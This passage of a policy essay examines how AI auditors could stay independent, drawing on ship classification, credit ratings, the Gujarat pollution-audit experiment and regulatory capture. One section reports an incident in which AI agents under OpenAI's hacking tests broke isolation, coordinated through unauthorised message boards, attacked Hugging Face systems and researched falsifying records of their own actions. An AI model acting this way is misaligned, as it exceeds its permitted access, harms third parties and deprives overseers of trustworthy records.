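The White House accord of 29 September 2026 could create demand for audits sooner, because it needs no vote in Congress. But it does not define who qualifies as an auditor, as Desai pointed out, so it gives no particular certifier much power.

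The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to test their most capable models for systemic risks and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. A developer can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched properly and could not find a qualified evaluator.

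The second exception gives smaller states an opening, because each competent evaluator in Europe makes it harder for a developer to say it could not find one. But these evaluators test models rather than issue certificates, so the code creates more demand for technical skill than for a certifier's approval.

Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the binding law behind it, the EU's AI Act. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that refused outside evaluators would not automatically be fined, but it would have to convince the Commission that its own methods were good enough.

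### How much change a certificate can buy

A developer will make a change that a certifier asks for if this costs less than going elsewhere. In symbols, the certifier can obtain the change only if

C < V − A

where C is the cost of the change, V is what this certificate is worth to the developer, and A is the value of the easiest acceptable alternative, after subtracting whatever that alternative costs. The alternative might be another certifier, a fine or withdrawal from a market.

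Suppose an auditor in Oslo refuses to sign until a developer delays a new model by a month for further safety tests. The model would raise the developer's revenue by 20%, and its only alternative is to go without an audit and pay the fine. The table compares the cost of the delay with the largest fines for three imaginary developers. The first has just enough revenue to fall under the Illinois law. The second has just enough revenue, averaged over three years, to reach the FRONTIER Act's higher level. The third has revenue of $30 billion a year.

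| Yearly revenue | Revenue lost in a month's delay | Illinois fine | FRONTIER Act fine for 30 days | EU maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $8 million | $1–3 million | $30 million | €15 million |
| $1.67 billion | $28 million | $1–3 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| $30 billion | $500 million | $1–3 million | $30 million | $900 million |

In these illustrative figures, the Illinois fine is smaller than the cost of the delay in every row. For the smallest developer, a $3 million fine would exceed that cost only if the new model added less than about 7% to revenue. The largest developer earns $3 million in under an hour. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine would be enough to make the two smaller developers comply, and the European fine, which grows with revenue, could be enough for all three.

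The comparison probably understates the power of the Illinois law. Large companies usually obey laws even when the fines are small, because open defiance brings bad publicity and further lawsuits, and may breach their contracts. The comparison may also overstate the cost of the delay, since some customers would wait a month. But customers who leave for a faster rival may never come back.

A more serious problem for the auditor in Oslo is that the developer can hire someone else. If a rival auditor would sign without the delay, and switching would cost $2 million in fees and staff time, then V − A is $2 million. The size of the fine no longer matters, because the law creates demand for an audit that either auditor can meet.

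An auditor with $2 million of leverage could still get a developer to make cheap changes, such as redoing a badly designed test, keeping better records or putting a named person in charge of shutting a model down. Some of these changes might improve safety a good deal. But the auditor could not obtain a long delay or a costly redesign unless rival auditors insisted on the same thing.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would give an IVO more leverage in extreme cases. If an order blocked the new model for 45 days, the largest developer in the table would lose $750 million. It would accept the $500 million delay if it put the chance of such an order above about 67%. If it expected a full 90-day order to follow the first, it would accept the delay at any chance above about 22%. For an ordinary weakness in testing, though, the chance of an emergency order would be close to zero.

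### Insurers, corporate buyers and governments

Insurers made ship classification valuable, but many are moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to ask how well anyone manages it. But exclusions leave businesses looking for cover elsewhere, and another provider can offer it in return for an inspection.

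The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, published a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025 for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. An outside auditor checks an agent against the standard, and a certificate can help the agent's provider obtain insurance. This arrangement resembles early ship registers, which also supplied information for pricing risks.

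However, AIUC-1 mainly concerns finished products, and many companies that sell agents build them on another company's model. They can add filters or limit what their agents do without asking the model's developer to change anything. The certificate would steer the developer only if enough of these companies chose models based on how easily agents built on them could pass.

Frontier developers are also harder to influence through insurance than shipowners are. A shipowner's bank will not lend against an uninsured ship, whereas a developer with large reserves can absorb ordinary losses itself. For a catastrophe that killed thousands of people, no insurer could offer enough cover to make a developer accept its conditions.

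Corporate buyers have more immediate leverage, since they can switch to another developer. A bank choosing an AI model may ask for certificates covering data security or AI management, such as the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that Anthropic holds. These requests concern harm that the bank would suffer, such as leaked records or wrong answers to customers. If a model helped a stranger build a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on people who had never bought anything from the developer. Buyers therefore have little reason to pay extra for protection against the risks that frontier safety mostly addresses.

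Governments do have a reason to care about such harm, because it would fall on their citizens. A smaller state could require a certificate for any model its ministries, hospitals or schools buy. Suppose six smaller states each spent $50 million a year with one developer, and all required the same certificate. Without it, the developer would lose $300 million a year in sales. One year of those sales would not justify the $500 million delay in the example above, but it would easily justify $20 million of additional testing.

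The states would need to be able to carry out their threat to withhold business. A ministry that had already built its services around one model would find it expensive to switch, and the developer would know this. The threat is more credible before the first contract, or when a certified rival offers something similar. It also helps if the states act together, because a developer could give up one small government's business more easily than that of six.

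Procurement also has a political advantage. The FRONTIER Act would override state audit laws but leave American states free to set rules for what they buy and use. Under the Act, a state such as Illinois could still refuse to buy uncertified models for its own agencies, and it could choose to accept a Norwegian certificate.

### Why ship class is harder to refuse

A shipowner who loses class risks nearly all of the ship's earnings, so V in the inequality is close to the value of the whole business. For a large developer under the Illinois law, V is a small fraction of the business's value, because the penalty is a fine the developer would barely notice, and the state has to bring a civil action to collect it.

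The shipowner also has worse alternatives. IACS sets minimum requirements for its member classification societies, so an owner is not supposed to be able to avoid a necessary repair by switching to another member. A single society therefore has little power to demand more than the others do, but together they can enforce a minimum that most owners have to accept.

AI auditors have no shared minimum standard of this kind. California's designation rules or the FRONTIER Act's licences could provide one, if the agencies in charge set demanding requirements and removed auditors that failed to meet them. Strict rules for its competitors would then give an auditor in Oslo more leverage, even if nobody gave it special status.

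Demand for ship classification is also harder to abolish than the Illinois audit requirement, which one act of Congress could end before the first auditor has filed a report. Insurers, lenders, cargo owners and governments in many countries want ships classified for their own reasons, so no single legislature could end that demand.

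## Independence when the audited company pays

Classification societies depend on fees from the owners whose ships they survey, and most American plans for AI audits would also let developers choose and pay their auditors. This "auditee pays" arrangement gives an examiner a reason to please the company it examines. The second premise, that the certifier stays independent, depends on how strong that reason is and what can weaken it.

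A certifier is independent if the developer cannot reward or punish it for its verdict, and cannot decide what it examines or publishes. Even a developer that pays a fixed fee can hire another certifier after a bad report, so the power to choose the certifier matters as much as the fee. A certifier's staff may also hope for a job at the developer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some assessors will come from AI companies and still hold shares that they cannot yet sell. A harsh report on their old employer could lower the value of those shares.

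Consulting work also ties an auditor to the company it audits. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for advising it. Koivula and Tlaie cite the case as a warning, because Andersen overlooked signs of fraud at a client it did not want to lose. The fees were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who handled Enron had far more to lose than the firm as a whole, so a large firm is not automatically independent.

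An examiner that takes no money from a developer can still lose its independence if the developer sets the terms of the examination. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by frontier developers, says developers may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This is sensible engineering advice, but it lets the company under examination choose the timing and depth. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can also influence whether and how assessors publish findings based on non-public information. Legislators can also get the scope wrong. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology notes that its scope was apparently too narrow to change much of what employers did.

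A conflict of interest gives an examiner a reason to be lenient, even if the examiner resists it. Regulatory capture is a lasting condition in which an overseer has come to serve the industry, and it can develop without any fee. An incompetent auditor should be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others, while a conflicted one makes mistakes that favour the client. BSA, a software industry association, complained that California's SB 813 sets few objective minimum qualifications for independent verification organizations (IVOs). This complaint is mainly about competence, and changing who pays would not fix the problem.

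### Why a paid certifier may reveal little

Even an honest certifier may have a commercial reason to tell buyers very little. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) modelled certifiers that learn what a seller knows and then choose how much to disclose. He found that in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

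A simplified example shows why. Suppose products' values are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and only the sellers know what each product is worth. The certifier passes every product worth more than nothing and charges $50. Buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless, so every seller pays. Certified products then sell for their average value, $50, and the certifier keeps all of it. If it published each product's exact value instead, its most profitable fee would be $25, only sellers of the better half would pay, and its revenue would drop from $50 to $12.50 per product on the market.

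An AI certificate with only the words "meets the standard" could hide large differences between developers in the same way. But the example relies on buyers assuming the worst about anything uncertified. Buyers of frontier AI do not, since they already use models that nobody has certified as safe.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro reached a much less favorable conclusion about competition. In their model, a borrowing company sees its credit rating first and pays only if it decides to use it. Because some investors take ratings at face value, an agency gains by inflating a rating whenever the fee is worth more than the expected damage to its reputation. A second agency can worsen the problem, because the company can buy whichever rating is more flattering.

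The two results differ largely because of what the seller can hide. Suppose five honest auditors each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their errors are independent. A developer that quietly tried three of them would have a 49% chance of getting at least one pass, rising to 67% if it tried all five. Connecticut's new pilot scheme, which AI Frontiers describes, lets the state approve up to five IVOs, so even a short list gives developers ample opportunity to shop for a pass if failed attempts stay secret.

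Having developers pay for their own audits has one advantage. If everyone expects developers to obtain a certificate, a developer without one looks as though it has something to hide. No one can draw that inference when buyers commission the certificates. The goal should therefore be to make it safe for auditors to write unfavorable reports, which may not require someone else to pay.

An auditor has a financial reason to soften a report if

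p × F > q × L

where F is the future profit it expects from the client and p is how much a bad report raises the chance of losing that client. On the other side, q is the chance that someone exposes the softened report, and L is what exposure would cost the auditor. Suppose an auditor expects $5 million in profit from a developer over the next five years, and a bad report would raise the chance of dismissal by 40 percentage points. Honesty then costs it $2 million on average. If the chance of exposure is 10%, exposure would have to cost more than $20 million to outweigh that.

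### Ships that changed society

The shipping newspaper TradeWinds reported the case of the *Transatlantic*, a small cargo ship built in 1997, as an example of "class jumping", or switching classification societies in the hope of more lenient treatment.

The evidence for the practice seems to be more than anecdotal. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, studied 7,500 vessels over six years of port inspections. Their statistical model estimates changes of flag and class together, since an owner may make both for the same reason. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change. According to the working-paper version of the study, ships that had changed before were also more likely to change.

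These results are consistent with owners shopping for leniency, but they do not show that the new society was more lenient, and we cannot tell from inspection records alone why an owner moved. Inspectors use a ship's flag and society to decide which ships to target, so an owner might move to a society with a better reputation to attract less attention. A new owner may also prefer a different society.

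The tanker *Erika* is the best-known suspected case. Built in 1975, it moved from Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA in 1998. RINA surveyed it that year during steel repairs, and again in November 1999, when the surveyor found corrosion that needed closer examination. The ship kept its class, but the following month it broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil.

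The *Prestige*, another ageing tanker, broke up off north-western Spain in November 2002 and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of oil. But the American society ABS had classed it since its delivery in 1976, so its owners had not shopped around. It had its five-year renewal survey, with steel repairs, in China in 2001 and an annual survey in Dubai six months before the disaster. A ship can therefore pass its surveys and still fail disastrously without any change of society, and a rule against shopping around would not have saved the *Prestige*. Courts later treated the two societies very differently.

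IACS tightened its transfer rules after the *Erika* sank. When a ship moves between members, the old society must give the new one the ship's survey record and any outstanding conditions of class. The new society cannot issue a full class certificate until the owner has dealt with overdue surveys and repairs. Owners can still switch societies, but the bad findings go with the ship. The rules have less force when an owner leaves IACS members altogether, as many shadow-fleet owners have done.

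AI auditors could easily adopt this rule. A developer would disclose every auditor it had engaged or dismissed, and the outgoing auditor would pass unresolved findings to its successor. Brundage and colleagues suggest a related measure, standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors. SB 813 contains no handover rule, although California's Government Operations Agency could include one when it writes its criteria for IVOs.

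### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when auditors are paid differently comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 a court order had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported the readings to the plant and the regulator.

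Under the rules, the regulator could close a plant that submitted no audit and cut off its water and electricity. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants chose their own auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, then roughly $480. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently did not take all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

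The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system and left the other 240 in the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool raised for the study |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
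| Repeat readings during the study | None until near the end | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Technicians from independent engineering colleges took the repeat readings, known as backchecks, of the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year the researchers ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

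Under the ordinary system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. This pattern points to a conflict of interest, because careless auditors would also have reported some clean plants as dirty. The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 plants. Among those not also receiving extra government inspections, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform. (A standard deviation measures how much readings normally vary.) The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

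Plants were selected for the reform at random, so both results can be attributed to the package as a whole. The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment of auditors, central payment, a higher fee, backchecks and bonuses. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that the bonuses further improved accuracy in the second year. For the other components, they argue that a higher fee alone could just increase the auditor's profit, that with backchecks alone auditors who needed to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and that random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the work.

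Nine firms in the first year and fifteen in the second audited plants under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the reform. The improvement therefore came from how auditors behaved under the new terms, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Ordinary audits were also subject to the three-year limit and the threat of decertification, yet 29% of their readings were still false. Koivula and Tlaie recommend rotating AI assessors after a set period, but the Gujarat results suggest that rotation does little if the company picks the replacement.

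Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, and there are good reasons to expect a smaller effect in AI. If a dozen developers each had one audit a year, a 20% backcheck would cover two or three audits, too few to rank auditors reliably. A second team can rerun a test on the same model, much as a second technician can sample the same chimney, but it can't as easily recheck a judgement about whether managers would stop a dangerous release. Models may also behave differently when tested, as plants could when they knew the date of an auditor's visit.

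The Gujarat regulator also had unusually strong powers and used them. The researchers linked 8,627 inspections to 4,269 later actions, from warning letters to orders cutting off a plant's electricity. The Illinois fines are tiny for a large developer, so a truthful audit there might improve reports without changing the developer's behaviour much.

### California's fee rule

Under the text of SB 813 that GovBuddy reproduces, an IVO may take money from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not on terms that make the payment or its size depend on the result. The agency must consider this when it designates an IVO, along with whether the IVO is free from the company's management and control. Conflicts of interest that impair independence can count towards losing the designation, and each IVO must report changes in its funding every year.

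The rule stops clients from paying only for ratings they like, which is the source of the harm in Bolton and colleagues' model. It has a precedent in credit ratings. According to Duflo and colleagues, a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies required payment up front.

But the rule does not remove the auditor's interest in future work, because a developer can pay this year's fee in full and choose another auditor next year. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Investors paid one agency, and the rated companies paid the other. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as one would expect if future business mattered in addition to the fee for a single rating.

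The phrase "reasonable market rates" may also protect less than it seems to. In Gujarat, the market rate for audits was too low to cover the measurements. When buyers want only a signature, competition drives the price down to the cost of providing one. California could avoid this by requiring minimum hours or specific tests, or by publishing what each IVO charges and how many people it assigns.

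### METR and the OpenAI credits

An inquiry in the summer of 2026 shows how investigators can have ties to a company that pays them no fee. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened.

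METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment from OpenAI. METR did use about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR used the credits to run a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. OpenAI therefore supplied both the evidence and the main tool for analyzing it. METR needed the models' help because there were over a thousand very long transcripts, and it acknowledges leaving much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

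The credits probably threaten METR's independence less than $400,000 in cash would, since METR could not pay salaries with them. OpenAI's control of the scope mattered more. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the inquiry, explains in a post that it did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, but the inquiry covered neither. The investigators could explain in detail what the agents did and why, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

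OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* accurately describes the third-party assessment as one of "model behavior", but a hurried reader could still mistake it for an assessment of the company.

OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the published version, while the private version contained more than a hundred. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, METR says it depends on good working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It says these concerns "impacted judgment calls"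 in the drafting, but it stands by its findings.

In the inequality above, F is normally money, but here it was future access. A group that refuses all payment can still lose that access, which could be worse for it than losing a client.

Some evidence does suggest the inquiry was independent. When the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them broader sets of transcripts. The published findings were embarrassing, and one was that agents had researched how to falsify records of their own actions. The inquiry seems to have been fairly independent in establishing the facts within its scope, but much less independent in choosing which facts to examine.

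### Proposals to change who chooses and pays

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes the plan closest to the Gujarat reform. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each job. But companies would opt in, so a developer could stay out or leave after a harsh report, which would again give auditors as a group a reason to keep it happy. The paper also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politics. A clearinghouse under direct government oversight would be open to the same political pressure.

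Koivula and Tlaie propose a private fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select and pay the assessors. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million on 2025 figures. No single developer could then punish an assessor by dismissing it, but the developers together would still finance the fund, and they share an interest in lenient assessments. In Gujarat the researchers provided the money, not the polluters, so the results there do not show that such a fund would work. A contribution fixed by law would be safer than one that developers could withdraw.

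Random assignment could also work without a shared fund if a regulator drew the auditor's name and the developer paid a set fee. The main obstacle is the shortage of qualified auditors. Almost any certified team could audit a textile plant, but a frontier audit may need specialists in biological weapons one year and in computer security the next, and a random draw could send the wrong ones. The regulator could draw from a shortlist of suitable firms, but if the list had only two, the developer would have a good idea of which firms to win over.

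AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers with their own money at stake would insist on strict audits. This works best for ordinary losses. An insurer with $2 billion in capital loses $2 billion whether a catastrophe costs $2 billion or $200 billion, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger one. Relatedly, Koivula and Tlaie contrast the global, systemic risks of AI with the localised risks of cars.

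Governments could also fund assessors. The think tank interface proposes that the European Union's AI Office accredit assessors, and that the Office and member states support them with grants and competitions. Public funding would free assessors from relying on developers' money but make them dependent on governments, which may want to protect a domestic company or avoid a dispute with the United States.

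Some milder measures would leave developers paying their auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial ties and for waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. These measures are worth having, but METR still had financial ties after disclosing them in detail. If a government could adopt only a few changes, the Gujarat evidence supports taking the choice of auditor away from the developer, paying auditors enough for the work and repeating some of the tests. It supports disclosure or rotation alone less strongly.

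### Who owns the certifier

Classification societies have tried several forms of ownership. A foundation owns DNV, a charity owns Lloyd's Register, Bureau Veritas is listed on the Paris stock exchange, and ABS is a non-profit. All four charge the owners of the ships they survey, so none of these forms removes the basic conflict of interest.

A certifier's ownership affects how hard its managers push for more business. A foundation has no outside shareholders expecting dividends, so it can more easily turn away a client. Shareholders in a listed certifier usually want growth, although they also lose money if a scandal ruins its reputation. A non-profit that charges fees needs clients to pay its staff, and one that lives on donations needs donors, some of whom may have made their money from shares in an AI company. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic support too unpredictable to sustain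 the field.

The shipping record does not clearly show whether non-profit status makes classification societies more independent. ABS's non-profit status did not prevent the loss of the *Prestige*, but one casualty is weak evidence about a form of ownership, and the societies also differ in size, history and clients.

Nobody can buy a foundation, which gives foundation ownership one clear advantage for AI. A developer or one of its large investors could take a stake in a listed certifier or buy a promising start-up outright.

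Having many clients may matter more for a certifier's independence than who owns it. If a certifier earns $1 billion a year from ships, factories and power plants, losing a $5 million AI client costs it 0.5% of its revenue. A start-up with three such clients would lose a third. This favours firms like DNV over new specialist auditors, but the Andersen case shows that having many clients does not guarantee independence. The certifier would also have to ensure that the pay and promotion of its AI staff did not depend on keeping a particular developer as a client.

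### What a foreign base changes

Basing the auditor in Oslo does little to change these incentives. The developer would still pay for the audit, and an auditor with no other AI clients would be especially anxious to keep its first one. A foreign auditor also gives developers one more firm to try when they dislike another auditor's findings. The tanker *Erika* moved from a French classification society to an Italian one while flying the Maltese flag, so an international market did not prevent owners from changing examiners.

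The terms on which auditors worked in Gujarat mattered more than who they were, so a Norwegian auditor on ordinary commercial terms should face much the same pressure as an American one.

Some personal ties to developers may be weaker abroad. Fewer engineers in Oslo than in San Francisco hold shares in a frontier developer or have friends who work for one. The difference will shrink as developers open more European offices like those of OpenAI and Anthropic in Zurich. Smaller states can also have financial interests in developers. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns shares in Alphabet and Microsoft, and Singapore's fund GIC has invested in Anthropic. If either state owned or financed a certifier, it would need to keep the certifier well separated from the people who manage those investments.

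Basing a certifier abroad helps its independence most when public money pays for the audits. An American agency that funded audits might face pressure to protect an American developer, while a smaller state has no developer of its own to protect. The smaller state could also set better terms by law for certifiers based there. For example, it could have a public body assign each job, require payment in advance, make auditors hand over unresolved findings, and pay a national laboratory to repeat a sample of the tests.

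A developer free to choose its auditor would have little reason to accept such terms if an American auditor offered easier ones. The stricter terms would protect the certifier's independence, but it would get little work unless a regulator, insurer or large customer required a certificate issued under them.

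## Regulatory capture and competition between states

A smaller state could also compete for AI certification by offering lenient terms. Small states have competed for ship registrations this way for a century. A government might offer such terms because an industry has won it over or because they bring in money.

### Money, outlook and information

In the classic account of the first possibility, *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that an industry seeks out regulation, which is as a rule "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A rule that raises prices slightly costs each voter too little to be worth fighting, but it is worth a great deal to the few companies it protects, and they can reward politicians with votes and money. Stigler thought companies usually prefer a barrier against newcomers to a subsidy, because they would have to share the subsidy with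 newcomers.

In this theory, a captured government regulates too much. Most people who worry about AI certifiers fear the opposite, that the overseer will go easy on the industry. Both can happen at once. A $5 million audit is trivial for a developer with $30 billion in revenue but may ruin a start-up, so a large developer could welcome a compulsory audit and still want a lenient auditor. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives a similar example from medicine, where large drug companies can afford to prove a new drug safe far more easily than small ones can.

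Money is the most familiar route to capture. The US Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the banks it supervised, and those banks could switch to another regulator. Kwak (2014) writes in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that the agency seemingly courted banks by promising lax rules. It let one bank, IndyMac, backdate new capital to look sounder than it was. IndyMac failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency.

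Kwak focuses mainly on a second route to capture, a shared outlook. Regulators tend to trust people they see as their own kind, people of higher status and people they know socially, and they can come to share an industry's view without being bribed. When staff from a new American consumer protection agency visited a large financial company in 2010, an executive mistook a bank regulator for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the regulator told him. The conditions for this also exist in frontier AI. Hadfield and Clark (2026) note in *Regulatory Markets* that the founder of METR and a former head of AI safety at the US government's testing institute had both worked at OpenAI. This doesn't prove that either person has been captured, since most of the relevant skill comes from such a background.

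The third route is governments' reliance on companies for information, which can skew decisions even when everyone acts in good faith. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that a regulator can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but governments know about frontier models largely what developers have chosen to tell them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for help to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the answer.

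A certifier that moves to Oslo still depends on the developer for information, and that dependence could get worse if Oslo has fewer former developer staff who know what to ask for.

### Telling capture from honest agreement

An overseer that sides with a company may just think the company is right. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore ask anyone alleging capture to show more than an industry's satisfaction with a rule. The accuser must give a definite account of the public interest that could be proved wrong, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry, and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused part of the shift.

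Stigler's own evidence shows how hard the test is. He compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s and found looser limits where the average railway haul was longer. Railways competed with trucks mainly over short distances, so he attributed the pattern to railway interests. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, relay another explanation, which is that sparsely populated states have longer hauls and heavy trucks also endanger fewer people there.

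Stigler mentions a more convincing detail in passing. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks serving two or more railway stations to loads of 7,000 pounds, and trucks serving only one to 14,000 pounds. Road damage can't explain that rule, because a truck does the same damage whether or not it competes with a train. The best evidence of capture is often a provision that makes sense only as a favour.

By this standard, OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the Illinois audit law is not evidence of capture, though a clause exempting models that only those two companies make would be.

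A certifier's record of approvals is only limited evidence of whether it has been captured. Suppose an honest certifier passes 80% of developers because most of them comply, and a captured one passes 95%. If we initially put the chance of capture at 20%, and the certifier then passes ten developers in a row, that chance rises only to about 58%. Repeating some of its tests, as the backchecks in Gujarat did, would give us better evidence, as would reading its correspondence with the developer or checking whether its verdicts changed after a large contract.

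Regulatory capture through a shared outlook is the hardest kind to detect. Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that he cannot isolate its effect, because regulators always have several reasons for their decisions. Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie (2025) reviewed 39 studies in *Cultural capture among regulators* and found ten proposed mechanisms.

Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would do better to abolish or replace it. They expect weak capture to be common. A somewhat captured AI certifier could therefore still be worth having, unless people trusted its certificate enough to skip other precautions.

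### Open ship registries

Every merchant ship needs a flag, and many countries give theirs only to ships with local owners. An open registry accepts owners from anywhere. *Panama Ship Registry, Challenges and Future* (Franco, 2025), a presentation by the registry's head, reports that Panama dropped its restrictions on owners' nationality and residence in 1925 and had 8,814 ships a century later. A foreign owner needs only an agent who lives in Panama (Opportimes, 2026).

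Shipowners choose open registries for lower taxes, less paperwork and the freedom to hire cheaper crews. The ten largest now hold 55% of the world's tonnage, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. Greek owners control the largest fleet, but only 789 ships fly the Greek flag.

The registering state earns an initial fee, a yearly tax on tonnage and charges for documents. These sums are small for the shipping industry but can be large for the state. Around 2000, Liberia's registry earned less than $20 million a year, yet this was a substantial part of the government's revenue. American companies in Virginia run the registries of Liberia and the Marshall Islands, and Liberia's began in 1948 as the project of a former US secretary of state. Panama's president has stressed that his country's flag, by contrast, is "not a maritime franchise", according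 to MarineLink.

A registry has a financial reason to lower its standards if

N × f > s × H

where N is the number of extra ships it would attract and f is what it earns from each. H is the extra harm those ships would do worldwide, and s is the share of that harm that falls on the registering state. Suppose laxer rules would attract 1,000 ships paying $10,000 a year each, and would cause $200 million of extra harm. A state that suffered 1% of the harm would gain $10 million and lose $2 million. One that suffered 10% would lose $20 million and should refuse. Small states are tempted because the oil mostly washes up on someone else's coast.

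Gabon is a recent example. A company in the United Arab Emirates runs its registry, which grew quickly in 2023 and 2024 by taking in tankers from the shadow fleet.

The same thing can happen inside a large country. Citibank put its credit card business in South Dakota because the state offered favourable rules, according to Kwak. Federal law then let the bank charge customers across the country any interest rate South Dakota allowed, so California had to accept South Dakota's lenient rules. In 1996 the Supreme Court extended this to late fees, although 25 states had sided with the Californian customer who sued.

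### How ports and the European Union pushed standards up

For a long time, ports mostly trusted a foreign ship's papers. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of crude oil. Fourteen European maritime authorities signed an agreement in Paris in January 1982 to coordinate port state control, the inspection of foreign ships in their ports. An inspector who finds serious defects can detain the ship until the owner repairs them. The owner pays for the repairs and loses the ship's earnings in the meantime.

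The Paris authorities also sort flags into published white, grey and black lists based on three years of detentions. They compare each flag's detention rate with 7%, allowing for chance. A flag whose ships have had 1,000 inspections is on the white list with up to about 56 detentions and on the black list with more than about 84. Inspectors visit ships from flags with poor records more often, and can ban a ship from the region after repeated detentions. A lax flag therefore costs the owner money, which reduces N in the inequality above.

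Detentions fell from more than 9% of inspections in 2000 to roughly 4% in recent years. Safer ships could explain the drop, but inspectors don't choose ships at random, and they changed their selection method in 2011. Some of the worst ships may also have gone to trade elsewhere. The lists are therefore better for comparing flags in the same period than for measuring changes in safety over time.

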